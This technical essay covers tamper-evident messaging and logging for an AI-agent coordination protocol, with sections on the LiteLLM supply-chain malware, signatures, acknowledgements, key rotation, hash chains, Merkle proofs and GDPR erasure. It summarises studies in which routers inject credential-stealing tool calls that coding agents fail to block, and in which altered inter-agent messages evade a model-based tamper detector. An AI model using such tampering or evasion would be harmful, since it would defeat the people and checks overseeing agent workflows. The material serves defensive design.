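LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to many models. Companies often run it themselves, so it resembles a coordinator more closely than a router from an online marketplace does. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

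The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build process. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also traces the attack to Trivy, which exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, so a reviewer who read LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong.

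The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent what it found to a domain that used LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the project. According to OSV, the code also installed a background program called "System Telemetry Service", which fetched further instructions. Deleting the package was therefore not enough to clean a machine.

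Companies that had installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without specifying a version were at risk. Companies using the official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not at risk, because the image specified exact versions of its components. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that a check by the maintainers and an independent review by Veria Labs found no signs of compromise in the last 20 versions.

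Neither LiteLLM nor OSV lists altered messages among the malware's effects. If a coordinator were compromised in the same way, the stolen passwords alone could do lasting damage. A thief with the database password could rewrite the log a month after the company had removed the malware, unless someone had changed the password.

Attackers could exploit a separate flaw in LiteLLM without even the password. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the flaw's entry in the standard public catalogue, describes how someone without an account could send a specially written request and read the gateway's database, and perhaps modify it. Version 1.83.7 fixed this. NIST's page on the flaw (2026) shows that on 8 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, with a deadline for action three days later. If a coordinator keeps its log in an ordinary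 database, a flaw like this could let an outsider rewrite past entries.

Crosley reports another flaw, which let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its own credentials for model providers to an address the user chose. The software checked each request against a list of forbidden fields, but the list was incomplete and the check missed nested fields. A coordinator's checks on envelopes could easily contain the same kind of mistake, and a participant who found it could exploit it.

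### Whether recipients notice an altered message

The damage from an altered message depends partly on whether the recipient acts on it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, built a router that inserted one malicious tool call into a coding task. They wrote 400 such calls, including ones that steal credentials or add a harmful package, and tried each on three tasks based on real software bugs. None of the four agents tested (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any of the calls in any of the built-in modes tested.

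The router changed a harmless reply after the model had written it, whereas a prompt injection manipulates the model itself. Even a model that resists manipulation perfectly would therefore give no protection.

Claude Code's planning mode, one of those tested, allows the agent only to read files. That restriction is an instruction to the model, so it didn't stop a tool call that the router added after the model replied. Other modes have a second model review each action, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. When Fu and colleagues connected reviewers for Claude Code directly to the model providers, the reviewers stopped between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the model and on how well the router disguised the attack. A list of permitted websites and packages stopped 31% to 44%. The researchers avoided settings that ask a person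 to approve each step, so a careful developer might have caught some of the rest.

Alice has the same problem if she asks the coordinator whether the customer received $120, because the answer comes from the service she is checking. She would have to ask the bank, or contact the paying agent without going through the coordinator.

A developer who judged the router by whether bugs got fixed would also have had little reason to suspect an attack. In a further test with Claude Code and four models, the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points after an injection.

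Experiments on messages between agents support the same conclusion, although they used older models. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a hostile model intercepted the messages to one member of a team running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, trying to make the whole team produce a particular wrong result or refuse to work. The attack's success rate ranged from 41% to 99% across 64 combinations of goal, task, software and team structure, and exceeded 70% in 50 of them. Teams running on stronger models resisted better.

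The attack's effect depended on the target's position. On biology questions in one software framework, the attack made the team give the wrong answer 41% of the time when the target was a junior agent, and 67% of the time when it was a senior agent that received the juniors' conclusions. A language model acting as coordinator would be in a position much like the senior agent's.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing teams of software-writing agents. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain without checking it, the attack succeeded at least 76% of the time. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it worked 45% to 69% of the time through the two technical roles. The researchers attribute ChatDev's greater resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase of the work. This partly supports using strict message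 formats like CHAP's, though such a format would still accept a credit of $1,200 in place of one of $120.

Subtler changes are harder to detect. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to alter messages while staying close to their original wording and meaning. The attack succeeded 72% to 95% of the time against teams running on Meta's Llama 3.1. A second model checked every message for signs of tampering, and the altered messages scored 68 to 83 out of 100 for evading detection. The blunter method from He and colleagues scored below 50 in the same tests. The success rates may slightly overstate the attack's strength, because the trained model chose its own goal for each task and could pick an achievable one.

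In both experiments, the attacker had less reach than a compromised coordinator would have. In He et al.'s experiment, the attacker altered only the messages to one agent, and in Yan et al.'s, the attacker controlled only some of the connections. A coordinator carries every message, so if Carol warned Alice and Bob that the figure looked wrong, a compromised coordinator could change her warning before either read it.

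## Having participants sign their own messages

If Carol signs her warning with a key that the coordinator doesn't hold, the coordinator can't change the warning without invalidating the signature. It can still drop the warning, and Alice and Bob will notice a change only if their own software checks the signature. The protection also depends on details that are easy to get wrong, starting with exactly which bytes Carol's software signs.

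### From message to signature

CHAP envelopes are written in JSON, a text format for structured data that can represent the same content in many ways. Most programs treat `{"credit":120,"to":"customer"}` and `{"to": "customer", "credit": 120.0}` as equivalent, but they are different strings of bytes, so a signature on one isn't valid for the other. If Alice's software signs the first and the coordinator's database stores the second, the signature check will fail even though nobody tampered with the message.

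The sender and the verifier therefore convert the message to one fixed layout, its canonical form. CHAP uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS, RFC 8785). According to *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages that agents can verify, JCS sorts the fields, writes each number in the shortest form that keeps its value, and escapes as few characters as possible. Both spellings above become `{"credit":120,"to":"customer"}`.

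*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person authorised an agent, sets out the signing procedure step by step. Applied to Alice's edit, it works like this:

1. Alice's software builds the whole envelope except the signature.
2. It converts the envelope to canonical form.
3. It signs the resulting bytes with her private Ed25519 key.
4. It adds the signature to the envelope and sends it.

The verifier removes the signature, computes the canonical form of the rest of the message, and uses Alice's public key to check the signature against that form. Shahid and colleagues also have the verifier check that the key was active at the relevant time and had not been revoked.

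Using a tested JCS library is safer than sorting the fields with home-made code. By default, Python writes 120.0 where JavaScript writes 120, so a Python agent and a TypeScript coordinator that only sort the fields could disagree about an honest message. *ZeroGate* (2026), a system for approving single agent actions, sorts fields with its own code, but according to its documentation, this is not a demonstrated standard across programming languages.

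JCS also can't help if an intermediary adds or removes fields. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for routers between agents and model providers, since even honest routers rebuild the replies they carry. In its scheme, the provider signs only what determines the agent's next action: the tool calls, in order, with their arguments, and the reason the model stopped. In tests, a small program beside the agent rejected every altered reply and no honest ones, and the checks added 0.0167% to the response time. A CHAP coordinator doesn't need to rebuild envelopes. It can store and forward them as they arrived, so the signature can cover the whole envelope.

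### What the signature must cover

An attacker can freely change any field that the signature leaves out.

| Field left out | What a bad coordinator could do |
|---|---|
| Sender | Move Alice's approval from her role as reviewer to her role as board member, if both use one key |
| Recipient | Send the paying agent an instruction that Alice wrote for the triage bot |
| Workspace | Count a "yes" from a training exercise in a real case |
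| Identifier | Submit Bob's vote again as if it were new |
| Time | Present last year's approval as today's |
| Method | Turn Alice's answer to a question into an approval |
| Content | Change $120 to $1,200 |
| The item under discussion | Count Bob's "yes" to $120 as a "yes" to $1,200 |

CHAP's signature covers the whole envelope except the signature material, which is enough for every row but the last. The last row depends on what Bob's software puts in the content. CHAP's sample log abbreviates each vote to "yea", so it doesn't show what the full message contains. If the message identified the vote only by number, the coordinator could tell Bob that vote 17 concerned $120 and tell the paying agent that it concerned $1,200. Bob's vote should therefore include the hash of Alice's signed edit.

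*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across networks, has agents sign the requests they send each other. The signature covers the method, path, target, time, request identifier, a one-time value called a nonce, and a hash of the content. The receiver rejects a request that has expired, names another target, or was signed with a key that doesn't belong to the claimed signer.

Designers sometimes forget to name the parties in a signed message. *Cryptanalysis of the RSA-CEGD protocol* (2008) describes a scheme for exchanging digital goods in which the seller's signed evidence contained a hash of the goods but no names. A buyer could pass both the goods and the evidence to someone else, to whom the evidence would look just as valid, and the seller would have no receipt from that person.

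One key can also serve several purposes. If Alice uses the same key to approve credits and to answer login challenges, an attacker might present an approval to her software as a login challenge and get it signed. *ZeroGate* guards against this by putting a fixed label with the purpose and version in front of the data it signs.

### Changing $120 to $1,200

Suppose Alice signs her edit for $120, and a compromised coordinator tries to show the paying agent $1,200 instead. If it changes the amount and keeps her signature, the signature check fails. If it signs the new version with its own key, the signature is valid but doesn't match Alice's public key. It could reuse an old edit in which Alice granted $1,200, but that edit names a different task.

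Removing the signature is more promising for the attacker, because a recipient that accepts unsigned messages will see nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues address this by configuring the recipient's software in advance with a list of which senders must sign and with which keys. The software gets this list at installation or directly from the signer, never through the intermediary. It then treats a missing signature as a failed one, so the attacker can only refuse to forward the message.

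All of these defences require the recipient to check signatures. The coordinator also checks them before it accepts an envelope, but a compromised coordinator can skip that step. A2A, which can carry the envelopes, lets owners sign their agent cards, but *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that its specification has no integrity fields for messages. A team that sends CHAP envelopes over A2A must therefore keep the signature inside the envelope and check it there.

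Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of signing. In their test system, one agent turned a user's request into a list of requirements, other agents proposed settings, and a program checked the final decision against the list. An attacker rewrote a requirement in transit. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the system went ahead with a decision that broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of 48 tasks without a signature and in none with one. The unsigned runs failed because the program checked the decision against the forged list.

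The signed system didn't complete any of the attacked tasks correctly either. It refused to act in 47 and failed for another reason in one. Agents that make payments would similarly refuse, so the customer wouldn't get $1,200, but she also wouldn't get her $120 until somebody stepped in.

Signing also did nothing about errors made before it. When Chen and colleagues inserted one malicious line ahead of the signing step, the share of decisions that broke the requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Google's Gemma 4 12B. In each of these cases, the list was already wrong when the system signed it. Likewise, if a customer uses an email to persuade the triage bot to draft a $1,200 credit, the bot's signature on that draft will be valid.

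### Checking the votes behind the order to pay

The coordinator writes five entries in the refund log, and two of them decide whether money moves. Entry 2023 closes the vote as approved, and entry 2024 orders the payment. The coordinator can sign both with its own key, and the signatures will verify even if nobody voted. Shahid and colleagues are right that a coordinator can't forge messages that participants sign, but the paying agent acts on the order to pay, which only the coordinator signs.

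The agent should therefore demand the evidence behind the order:

1. The coordinator attaches Alice's signed edit and the signed votes from Bob and Carol.
2. The agent checks all three signatures, using public keys that it didn't get from the coordinator.
3. It checks that the three messages belong to this workspace and task, and that both votes contain the hash of Alice's edit.
4. It compares the amount in the order with the amount in Alice's edit.
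5. It checks that Bob and Carol are two different people, that both may vote on credits, and that two votes are enough.
6. It checks that it hasn't already paid for this edit.

An order for $1,200 fails at step 4, an invented vote at step 2, and two copies of Bob's vote at step 5. The agent has to accept the messages from Alice, Bob and Carol as evidence even though the recipient field names the coordinator. A fixed program should carry out the checks, not a language model.

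This requires the agent to have the list of voters and the $100 limit, so the company loses some of the benefit of keeping its rules in one place. It can recover some of that benefit by having the finance department sign a policy document with a version number and an expiry date. The coordinator can then distribute the policy but can't change it or keep using an old version past its expiry date.

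*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026), a white paper for the company CoordX, takes the idea further. The record refers to its rules by hash, and every party's software applies those rules to the signed entries it holds, so no server announces results. The worked example is a document that named people must approve in a fixed order. The rules reject a record whose author is also an approver, and any decision made out of turn.

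Signed votes prove that two people agreed, but they can't prove that nobody objected. CHAP supports votes in which some members have a veto. If a fourth person, Dana, vetoes the credit, the coordinator can attach the votes from Bob and Carol and leave hers out. A company that wants the paying agent to respect vetoes should require an explicit signed "yes" from every member with a veto.

### When the message is a summary of signed records

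Counting votes is easy to check because the rule is exact. Checking is harder when an intermediary combines signed records into something new. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) tested such a case. Agents sign records of how they solved tasks, called trajectories, and upload them to a shared repository. A program there turns the trajectories into general instructions for other agents. The original agents do not sign these instructions.

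Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the repository and deletes, inserts, changes or reorders steps in the instructions. In the worst case, an agent's accuracy on a set of maths questions fell from 83.5% to 10.4%. The most successful attack, on a different model and another set of maths questions, made the model fail 92.4% of the tasks it had solved with the original instructions.

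As a defence, each agent downloaded some of the signed trajectories along with the instructions. It checked the signatures, and a language model then judged whether each step matched the trajectories. This caught 80% of the altered instructions on average (the detection rates given elsewhere in the paper for the same model average 77.5%) and accepted about 85% of the sound ones. A model that judged the instructions without signed trajectories caught only 47%. Using more trajectories helped up to about ten and made little difference after that.

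The study assumes that nobody can forge a signature, so the 20% that got through did so because comparing a summary with its sources is difficult. Checking added 8% to 20% to the time per task in one test, but took up to 382 seconds for complicated instructions in another. The agents ran on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and a stronger model might judge better.

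The refund workflow would have the same weakness if the coordinator sent the paying agent a sentence such as "the board supports a goodwill payment". Separate signed votes on an exact amount avoid this weakness.

### Acknowledgements and refusals

A coordinator that can't alter Carol's vote can still suppress it, and her own copy doesn't prove that the vote arrived. To prove that it did, she needs something the coordinator has signed. *Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (2007) defines evidence of receipt as evidence that the recipient creates and the sender keeps.

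In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) reject transport acknowledgements, web status codes, forwarding, storage and even presence in a log as proof that the recipient received a message. A green tick in Carol's browser, for example, may come from a web server in front of the coordinator rather than from the coordinator itself.

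A useful acknowledgement contains the hash of Carol's envelope, the word "accepted", the entry number, the current log head, the time and the coordinator's signature. If her vote is missing from the log a month later, she can show that the coordinator accepted it as entry 2022. Without the hash, the coordinator could claim it had acknowledged a different message.

The coordinator's signature matters even more on refusals, because CHAP's log omits refused messages. Suppose the coordinator rejects Carol's vote in a signed reply that gives "voting has closed" as the reason and 2021 as the latest log entry. If the log shows that voting closed at entry 2023, Carol can use the coordinator's signed statements to prove that the refusal was wrong, which she could not do with an unsigned error message.

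The Sello protocol in Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) includes refusals. The service that receives an agent's call signs a record of the action and its result: success, error or denied. On a laptop, creating a record took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Processing time is therefore a poor reason to sign acceptances but not refusals. Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted the protocol, and a bad coordinator has little reason to sign evidence against itself.

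If Carol gets no answer, an outsider can't tell whether the coordinator dropped her vote, the network lost it, or she never sent it. Carol can't solve this by asking for the acknowledgement first, since the coordinator would have to acknowledge a vote it hasn't seen. *Automatic Methods* calls an exchange fair if both sides end up with their evidence or neither gets anything of value. According to *Appending Data to Blockchain is not Sufficient for Non-repudiation of Receipt* (2023), many researchers consider non-repudiation impossible without a trusted third party. The paper argues that even if the message is posted on a blockchain, the recipient can still plausibly deny having received it.

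Carol's software can at least set a deadline. If no signed answer arrives within a minute, it resends the envelope with the same identifier, so the coordinator can't count her vote twice. If that fails, it sends a copy to an outside party that records the time. Carol can then prove that her vote existed by that time, though not that the coordinator received it.

An acknowledgement also covers only one step. The coordinator can accept every vote and never send the order to pay, and Alice's software can acknowledge a draft that she hasn't read.

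### Who holds the keys

If a company keeps everyone's private keys on the coordinator's server to avoid losing them, anyone who controls the server can sign a "yes" for Carol, so her signature is no evidence against the coordinator. A shared key has a similar flaw, because any participant who holds it could have made the signature. Chen and colleagues used a single shared key in their original runs. When they repeated the checks on all 832 stored requirement lists with a separate Ed25519 key for each run's signing agent, every verdict stayed the same, so separate keys did not reduce accuracy.

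Shared accounts can make it hard to tell who did what, even when the signatures are valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail system shows four sent from the agent's account. Because others could also use the account, nobody can establish who sent the fourth.

Alice can keep her key on a phone or a hardware token. An agent's key belongs in a small signing program outside the model, so that it never appears in a prompt. In many companies, the same administrators run both the triage bot and the coordinator and could copy the bot's key. The bot's signatures would then help against an outsider who had broken into the coordinator, but not against those administrators.

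A coordinator that supplies the web page where Alice approves credits can show her $120 while sending $1,200 to her key for signing. Her signing software should come from another source and display the amount it is about to sign.

A verifier also has to know which key belongs to whom. If the paying agent asks the coordinator for Carol's public key, the coordinator can supply one of its own and then sign as Carol. Shahid and colleagues require a verified identity, such as a company login, before a participant joins, and a signed record linking the participant to that identity. The paying agent should get the keys directly from the company's identity system or have them built in at installation.

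People also replace keys, a process called rotation. In CHAP, the old key signs a message that names the new one, and earlier signatures stay as they are. This works for planned changes but not after a theft, because the thief can use the old key to name a new key of their own. Someone else, such as the security team, must be able to revoke a stolen key without using it.

After a key is revoked, a verifier has to decide which of its signatures to accept. Suppose a thief copies Carol's key on Monday and the company revokes it on Wednesday. On Thursday, the thief signs a vote and dates it the previous Friday. A verifier that relies on the date in the message will accept the vote. Figuera's rule uses the time at which the log recorded the message, so the vote fails. Anything the thief got into the log between Monday and Wednesday still passes, and someone has to review those entries by hand.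 The rule also depends on accurate log times. If the coordinator runs the log, it can backdate entries too, so the time should come from an outside source, such as a transparency service's receipt.

### Checking a signature years later

An auditor who checks Carol's 2026 vote in 2033 will need the vote, her public key, the version of the policy that applied in 2026, and proof that the key was hers. If the company deletes Carol's account when she leaves, it may delete the only record that proves this. Alshammari and Bahsi propose that organisations keep dated records of who held each key, with a new identifier for every replacement. Revocation records should state who revoked the key, when the revocation took effect, and the period in which a thief may have had the key.

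The algorithms may not stay secure. A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public one, though SHA-256 is much less vulnerable. Nobody has proved that either is secure, so people or AI systems could find a new mathematical attack that breaks them sooner. Designs from November 2026, including *OpenAgenet* and the one by Chen and colleagues, still use Ed25519.

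In August 2024, NIST published a standard for ML-DSA, a replacement signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Figuera lists a commercial product, from Attested Intelligence, that already uses both ML-DSA-65, a version of this scheme, and Ed25519. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but even 15 of them add up to only about 50 kilobytes per refund. Shahid and colleagues leave quantum-resistant schemes to a future version of CHAP and mention hybrid options, which combine an old and a new algorithm.

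Switching to a new algorithm protects only new messages. If someone breaks Ed25519 in 2035, anybody could forge a vote from Carol dated 2026, and its signature would verify. Carol's real vote could be distinguished from a forgery only if independent evidence showed that it existed before the break. A company that must keep its records for decades should therefore collect that evidence from outside services now, and renew it under a newer algorithm before the old one is broken.

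## Keeping a log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

Carol's signature protects the text of her vote but not its place in the log. A deletion is visible only if each entry depends on the one before it.

### A chain of three entries

*halo-record*, Brian Kuan's Python package for recording what AI agents do, links its entries in a hash chain. According to its documentation, the software puts the previous entry's hash into each new entry, converts the entry to canonical form with JCS, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so it contains 64 zeros in place of the previous hash.

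Applied to the vote on the $120 credit, the rule gives a chain like this one (the four-character hashes are made up):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Bob votes yes | 3f9a | b51e |
| 2022 | Carol votes yes | b51e | 7c20 |
| 2023 | The coordinator closes the vote as approved | 7c20 | e4d8 |

Suppose the coordinator deletes Carol's vote. Entry 2023 still contains the hash of her entry, 7c20, but the entry before it is now Bob's, whose hash is b51e, so the link fails. The link from 2024 to 2023 still holds because entry 2023 hasn't changed. If the coordinator alters Carol's vote instead, entry 2022 gets a new hash and the same link fails.

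The coordinator can repair the link by writing b51e into entry 2023. That gives entry 2023 a new hash, which breaks the link from 2024, and repairing that link breaks the next. The coordinator therefore has to repair every later link in the log, which changes the log head.

### Recomputing the chain or cutting off its end

A coordinator that adds all the links itself can easily make the repair. In the refund log, it has to recompute four entries, which takes a tiny fraction of a second, and a laptop could redo millions in minutes. The new chain then passes every check. The *halo-record* documentation warns that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", and only someone who kept an old head would notice.

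Truncation, which means deleting the end of the log, takes even less work. If the coordinator deletes entries 2024 to 2026, no link breaks, because no remaining entry refers to them. In CHAP, truncation could also lead to a second payment, because software can rebuild a task's state from the log, and an approved vote with no order to pay looks like unfinished work.

One way to detect entries deleted from the end of a log is to store the number of entries separately. *Applying Cryptographic Attestation to Agentic Applications* (Sajid, 2026) describes how Dapr, an open-source system for running workflows, does this. Dapr signs events in batches and keeps a count of events and signatures in a metadata record. If an attacker deletes the last two of five signatures and the events they cover, the remaining three still form a valid chain, but the totals fall short of those in the metadata record,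 so Dapr refuses to load the workflow.

Sajid considers the gap closed, which seems too generous because the metadata is in the same database as the events, and the signing procedure Dapr documents doesn't cover the metadata. An attacker who can delete events can probably lower the count as well. The count is more useful if it is stored with the latest head on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

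### Signing the last head a participant saw

Participants can keep that copy. When Alice receives the notification in entry 2026, her software can save the entry number and the log head. If the log later ends at 2023, or entry 2026 has a different hash, she'll know the log has been changed. To convince anyone else, she also needs the coordinator's signature on the head, because otherwise the operator can say she made the head up. A signed acknowledgement that includes the head would provide that signature.

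CHAP's message format allows stronger protection because the envelope includes the previous entry's hash, so the sender's signature covers that hash along with the message. In the refund case, the paying agent signs entry 2025, which contains the hash of entry 2024. If the coordinator later deletes Carol's vote, it can recompute entries 2023 and 2024 because it wrote them, but it needs a new signature from the paying agent to update the hash in entry 2025.

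This protection begins only when a participant signs the next message. Until the paying agent reports back, the coordinator can delete Carol's vote and relink the entries. The gap may last seconds on a busy afternoon or two days over a weekend. Participants' software can shorten it by signing and submitting the current head every few minutes, even when it has nothing else to send. Signatures from people outside the operator's control give the most protection, because an operator who also holds the paying agent's key can sign entry 2025 again.

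The coordinator can also still truncate the log. Dropping entry 2025 and everything after Carol's vote also removes the signature that would have exposed the change. Participants therefore need to keep the latest head as well as sign it.

### The cost of naming the current head

Shahid and colleagues require the hash in each message to match the current head, mainly to stop replays. In a busy workspace, this rule would reject most honest messages. Suppose the workspace accepts 20 messages a second, and Bob's vote reaches the coordinator 100 milliseconds after his software reads the head. On average, two other messages enter the log in that time. If messages arrive at random, the chance that none enters in that time is e⁻², or about 14%, so about 86% of first attempts fail.

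A second attempt has the same odds, so Bob's software would need more than seven attempts on average. Each attempt also needs a new signature, because the head is part of what he signs. If his key is on a hardware token that requires a touch for each signature, he would have to touch it that many times to cast one vote.

The example assumes that most of the other entries come from the coordinator or from participants with faster connections. If everyone had Bob's delay, the workspace could not reach 20 messages a second, because each sender would have to see the previous entry before sending the next. That would limit the log to ten messages a second.

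The rule would have little effect on small workspaces. A support desk that handles 200 refunds in an eight-hour day, at 15 entries each, adds about one entry every ten seconds. With the same delay, around 1% of first attempts would fail. The real figure would be somewhat higher because messages come in bursts, for example when Bob and Carol receive the same request to vote.

Brightbeam's software may not apply the rule. In the quick start on PyPI's *chap-ag2* page, the participants' messages contain no head, yet every entry in the resulting log has a previous hash, so the coordinator appears to add the links. The example switches the chain on with an option. A team that relies on signed links should check what its participants sign.

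There are several ways to avoid the failed attempts, each with its own cost:

| Alternative | Failed attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator adds every link | None | Participants' signatures no longer protect earlier entries |
| The sender includes any head from the last minute, and the coordinator adds the exact link | Very few | The coordinator can still rearrange entries newer than that head, and must catch replays by their identifiers |
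| Each case has its own chain | About 2%, with 20 messages a second spread over 100 cases | The log has no single order across cases, and a whole case can disappear unless another log lists them all |
| The coordinator reserves the next place for one sender at a time | None | A 100 ms delay limits the log to ten messages a second, and a lost connection holds everyone up |

Accepting a recent head is probably the best choice for most workflows. CHAP already requires the coordinator to reject repeated identifiers, so this choice sacrifices little replay protection, and a minute gives Bob enough time to find his token.

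### When two coordinators lose contact

Honest operators can also end up with two conflicting logs. Suppose a company runs two copies of the coordinator and the connection between them fails just after entry 2022. Both copies have the votes from Bob and Carol, so each closes the vote in its own entry 2023 and orders the payment in entry 2024. The times in these entries differ, so their hashes differ. When the connection returns, the company has what engineers call a fork: two valid logs that are identical through entry 2022 and differ after that.

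The paying agent can prevent a double payment here by checking whether it has already paid for Alice's edit. It is worse if Dana's veto reached only one copy, because one log then shows the credit as approved and the other shows it as rejected.

Software can detect the fork because the entries of one log don't link to those of the other. Shahid and colleagues leave the resolution to the system's operators, who can't simply place one set of entries after the other, since the moved entries would need new previous hashes and participants have already signed the old ones. The operators can instead continue one log and add the other branch to it as evidence, with its original signatures, followed by entries stating which decisions stand. CHAP handles rollbacks similarly, by adding corrective entries and leaving the old ones in place.

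To prevent forks, some copies must stop accepting messages during a fault. A common method is to let a copy accept messages only while it is in contact with a majority of all copies. This takes at least three copies, because one out of two is not a majority. Participants who can reach only an isolated copy have to wait. The application framework Holochain uses a related method when a user runs the same chain on several devices. An outside service, the Chain Head Coordinator, keeps the devices from writing at the same time and creating a fork.

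A dishonest operator can also create a fork on purpose and show each branch to different people ("Catching a service that shows different histories to different parties").

### Merkle trees and their two proofs

Checking a long hash chain is slow because an auditor who has today's head and wants to confirm that Carol's vote is in the log must follow every link from the vote to the head. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this could take 800 MB of data for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed only 3 KB to prove that an event was in the log, and the efficient form of tamper-evident log originated with their design.

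They started from the Merkle tree, an older structure. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which serves as the log head. If the log consisted of only the last seven entries of the refund case, the tree would look like this:

| Hash | Computed from |
|---|---|
| A | The hashes of entries 2020 and 2021 |
| B | The hashes of entries 2022 and 2023 |
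| C | The hashes of entries 2024 and 2025 |
| D | The hash of entry 2026 and an empty place |
| E | A and B |
| F | C and D |
| Head | E and F |

To prove that Carol's vote is entry 2022, the coordinator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: the hash of entry 2023, A and F. The auditor already has the vote and the head, and checks the proof in three steps:

1. She hashes the vote and combines the result with the hash of entry 2023, which gives B.
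2. She combines A with B, which gives E.
3. She combines E with F and compares the result with the head.

If the coordinator has altered the vote, the result won't match. To hide the change by choosing other hashes, the coordinator would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which is infeasible.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to 1,048,576, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

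A consistency proof compares two heads. Suppose Carol saved the head right after her vote, when the log held only entries 2020 to 2022, and now wants to check that the seven-entry log still begins with those three. The coordinator sends her four hashes: A, the hash of entry 2022, the hash of entry 2023, and F.

Carol first computes the old head from A and the hash of entry 2022, treating the places of all later entries as empty. She then computes the new head from all four hashes. If both results match the heads she has, the first three entries are the same in both logs, because she used A and the hash of entry 2022 in both calculations. She can therefore tell that Bob's vote hasn't changed without downloading it.

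Crosby and Wallach call these membership proofs and incremental proofs. Incremental proofs were their main advance. With a hash chain, auditors had to examine every event between two heads, and an earlier design based on skip lists, another linked structure, required scanning the whole log. Speed is unlikely to be a problem either. On 2009 hardware, their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when it didn't have to make the signatures itself.

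A coordinator can rebuild a tree as easily as it can recompute a chain, so someone still has to keep the old heads. Crosby and Wallach have participants pass each signed head to auditors as soon as they receive it, and assume that at least one auditor is honest. They also stress that audits must be frequent, because an operator who knows that nobody will audit a new entry can change it undetected.

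A tree can also reduce contention for the head. The coordinator adds entries as they arrive and publishes a signed head at regular intervals, for example every second. Each participant's software checks that the new head extends the last one it received, then includes the new head in the participant's next message. Twenty people can then write at once without invalidating one another's signatures.

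### What to store and how to delete it

A log designed to expose every deletion can conflict with a legal duty to delete. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data that a company must keep by law. Shahid and colleagues advise against putting unnecessary personal data in log entries, but their example request includes the customer's complaint, and every accepted request becomes an entry. A company that followed the example could not remove the complaint later without breaking the chain.

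The most detailed official guidance on this conflict is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The guidelines concern blockchains, which are hash-linked logs with copies held by many parties. Many coordinators' logs are controlled by a single organisation, and parts of the guidelines don't apply to such chains, though the EDPB suggests that its protective measures could be useful there too. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law, and it warns that if nobody planned for deletion, the company may have to delete the entire chain.

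The choice of what to store therefore has to come before the first entry:

| What the log holds | What an auditor can check | What happens on deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Everything, from the log alone | Removing the text breaks the entry's hash |
| A plain hash | Whether a given file is the original | The company deletes the file, but people can still test guesses against the hash |
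| A salted hash | The same, if the auditor also gets the salt | The company deletes the file and the salt, and guessing no longer works |
| A reference, such as a file number | Only that a file existed, since someone may have replaced it | The company deletes the file |
| Encrypted text | Everything, with the key | The company destroys the key, and the unreadable text stays |

A salt is a long random value that the software hashes together with the content to prevent anyone from guessing the content. For something like the complaint, a salted hash and a reference to the file are usually the best choice. The sender's software has to compute the hash before signing, so that the signature covers an envelope containing only the salted hash. If Alice signs a letter this way, her signature can still be checked after the letter is gone, which would be impossible if she had signed the full text.

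The EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data. Once the company has deleted the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, unless someone has leaked the salt or broken the hash function. The legal position is still not completely settled, because, as Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* points out, the guidelines give too little detail on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

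Destroying keys is useful when copies are hard to find. If the company encrypts each customer's files with a separate key, destroying one key makes every copy of that customer's files unreadable, including those on old backups. This works only if no backup also contains the key. The EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually become too weak to protect data that a company keeps indefinitely. Keeping the encrypted file outside the log is therefore safer, because the company can then delete the file as well as the key.

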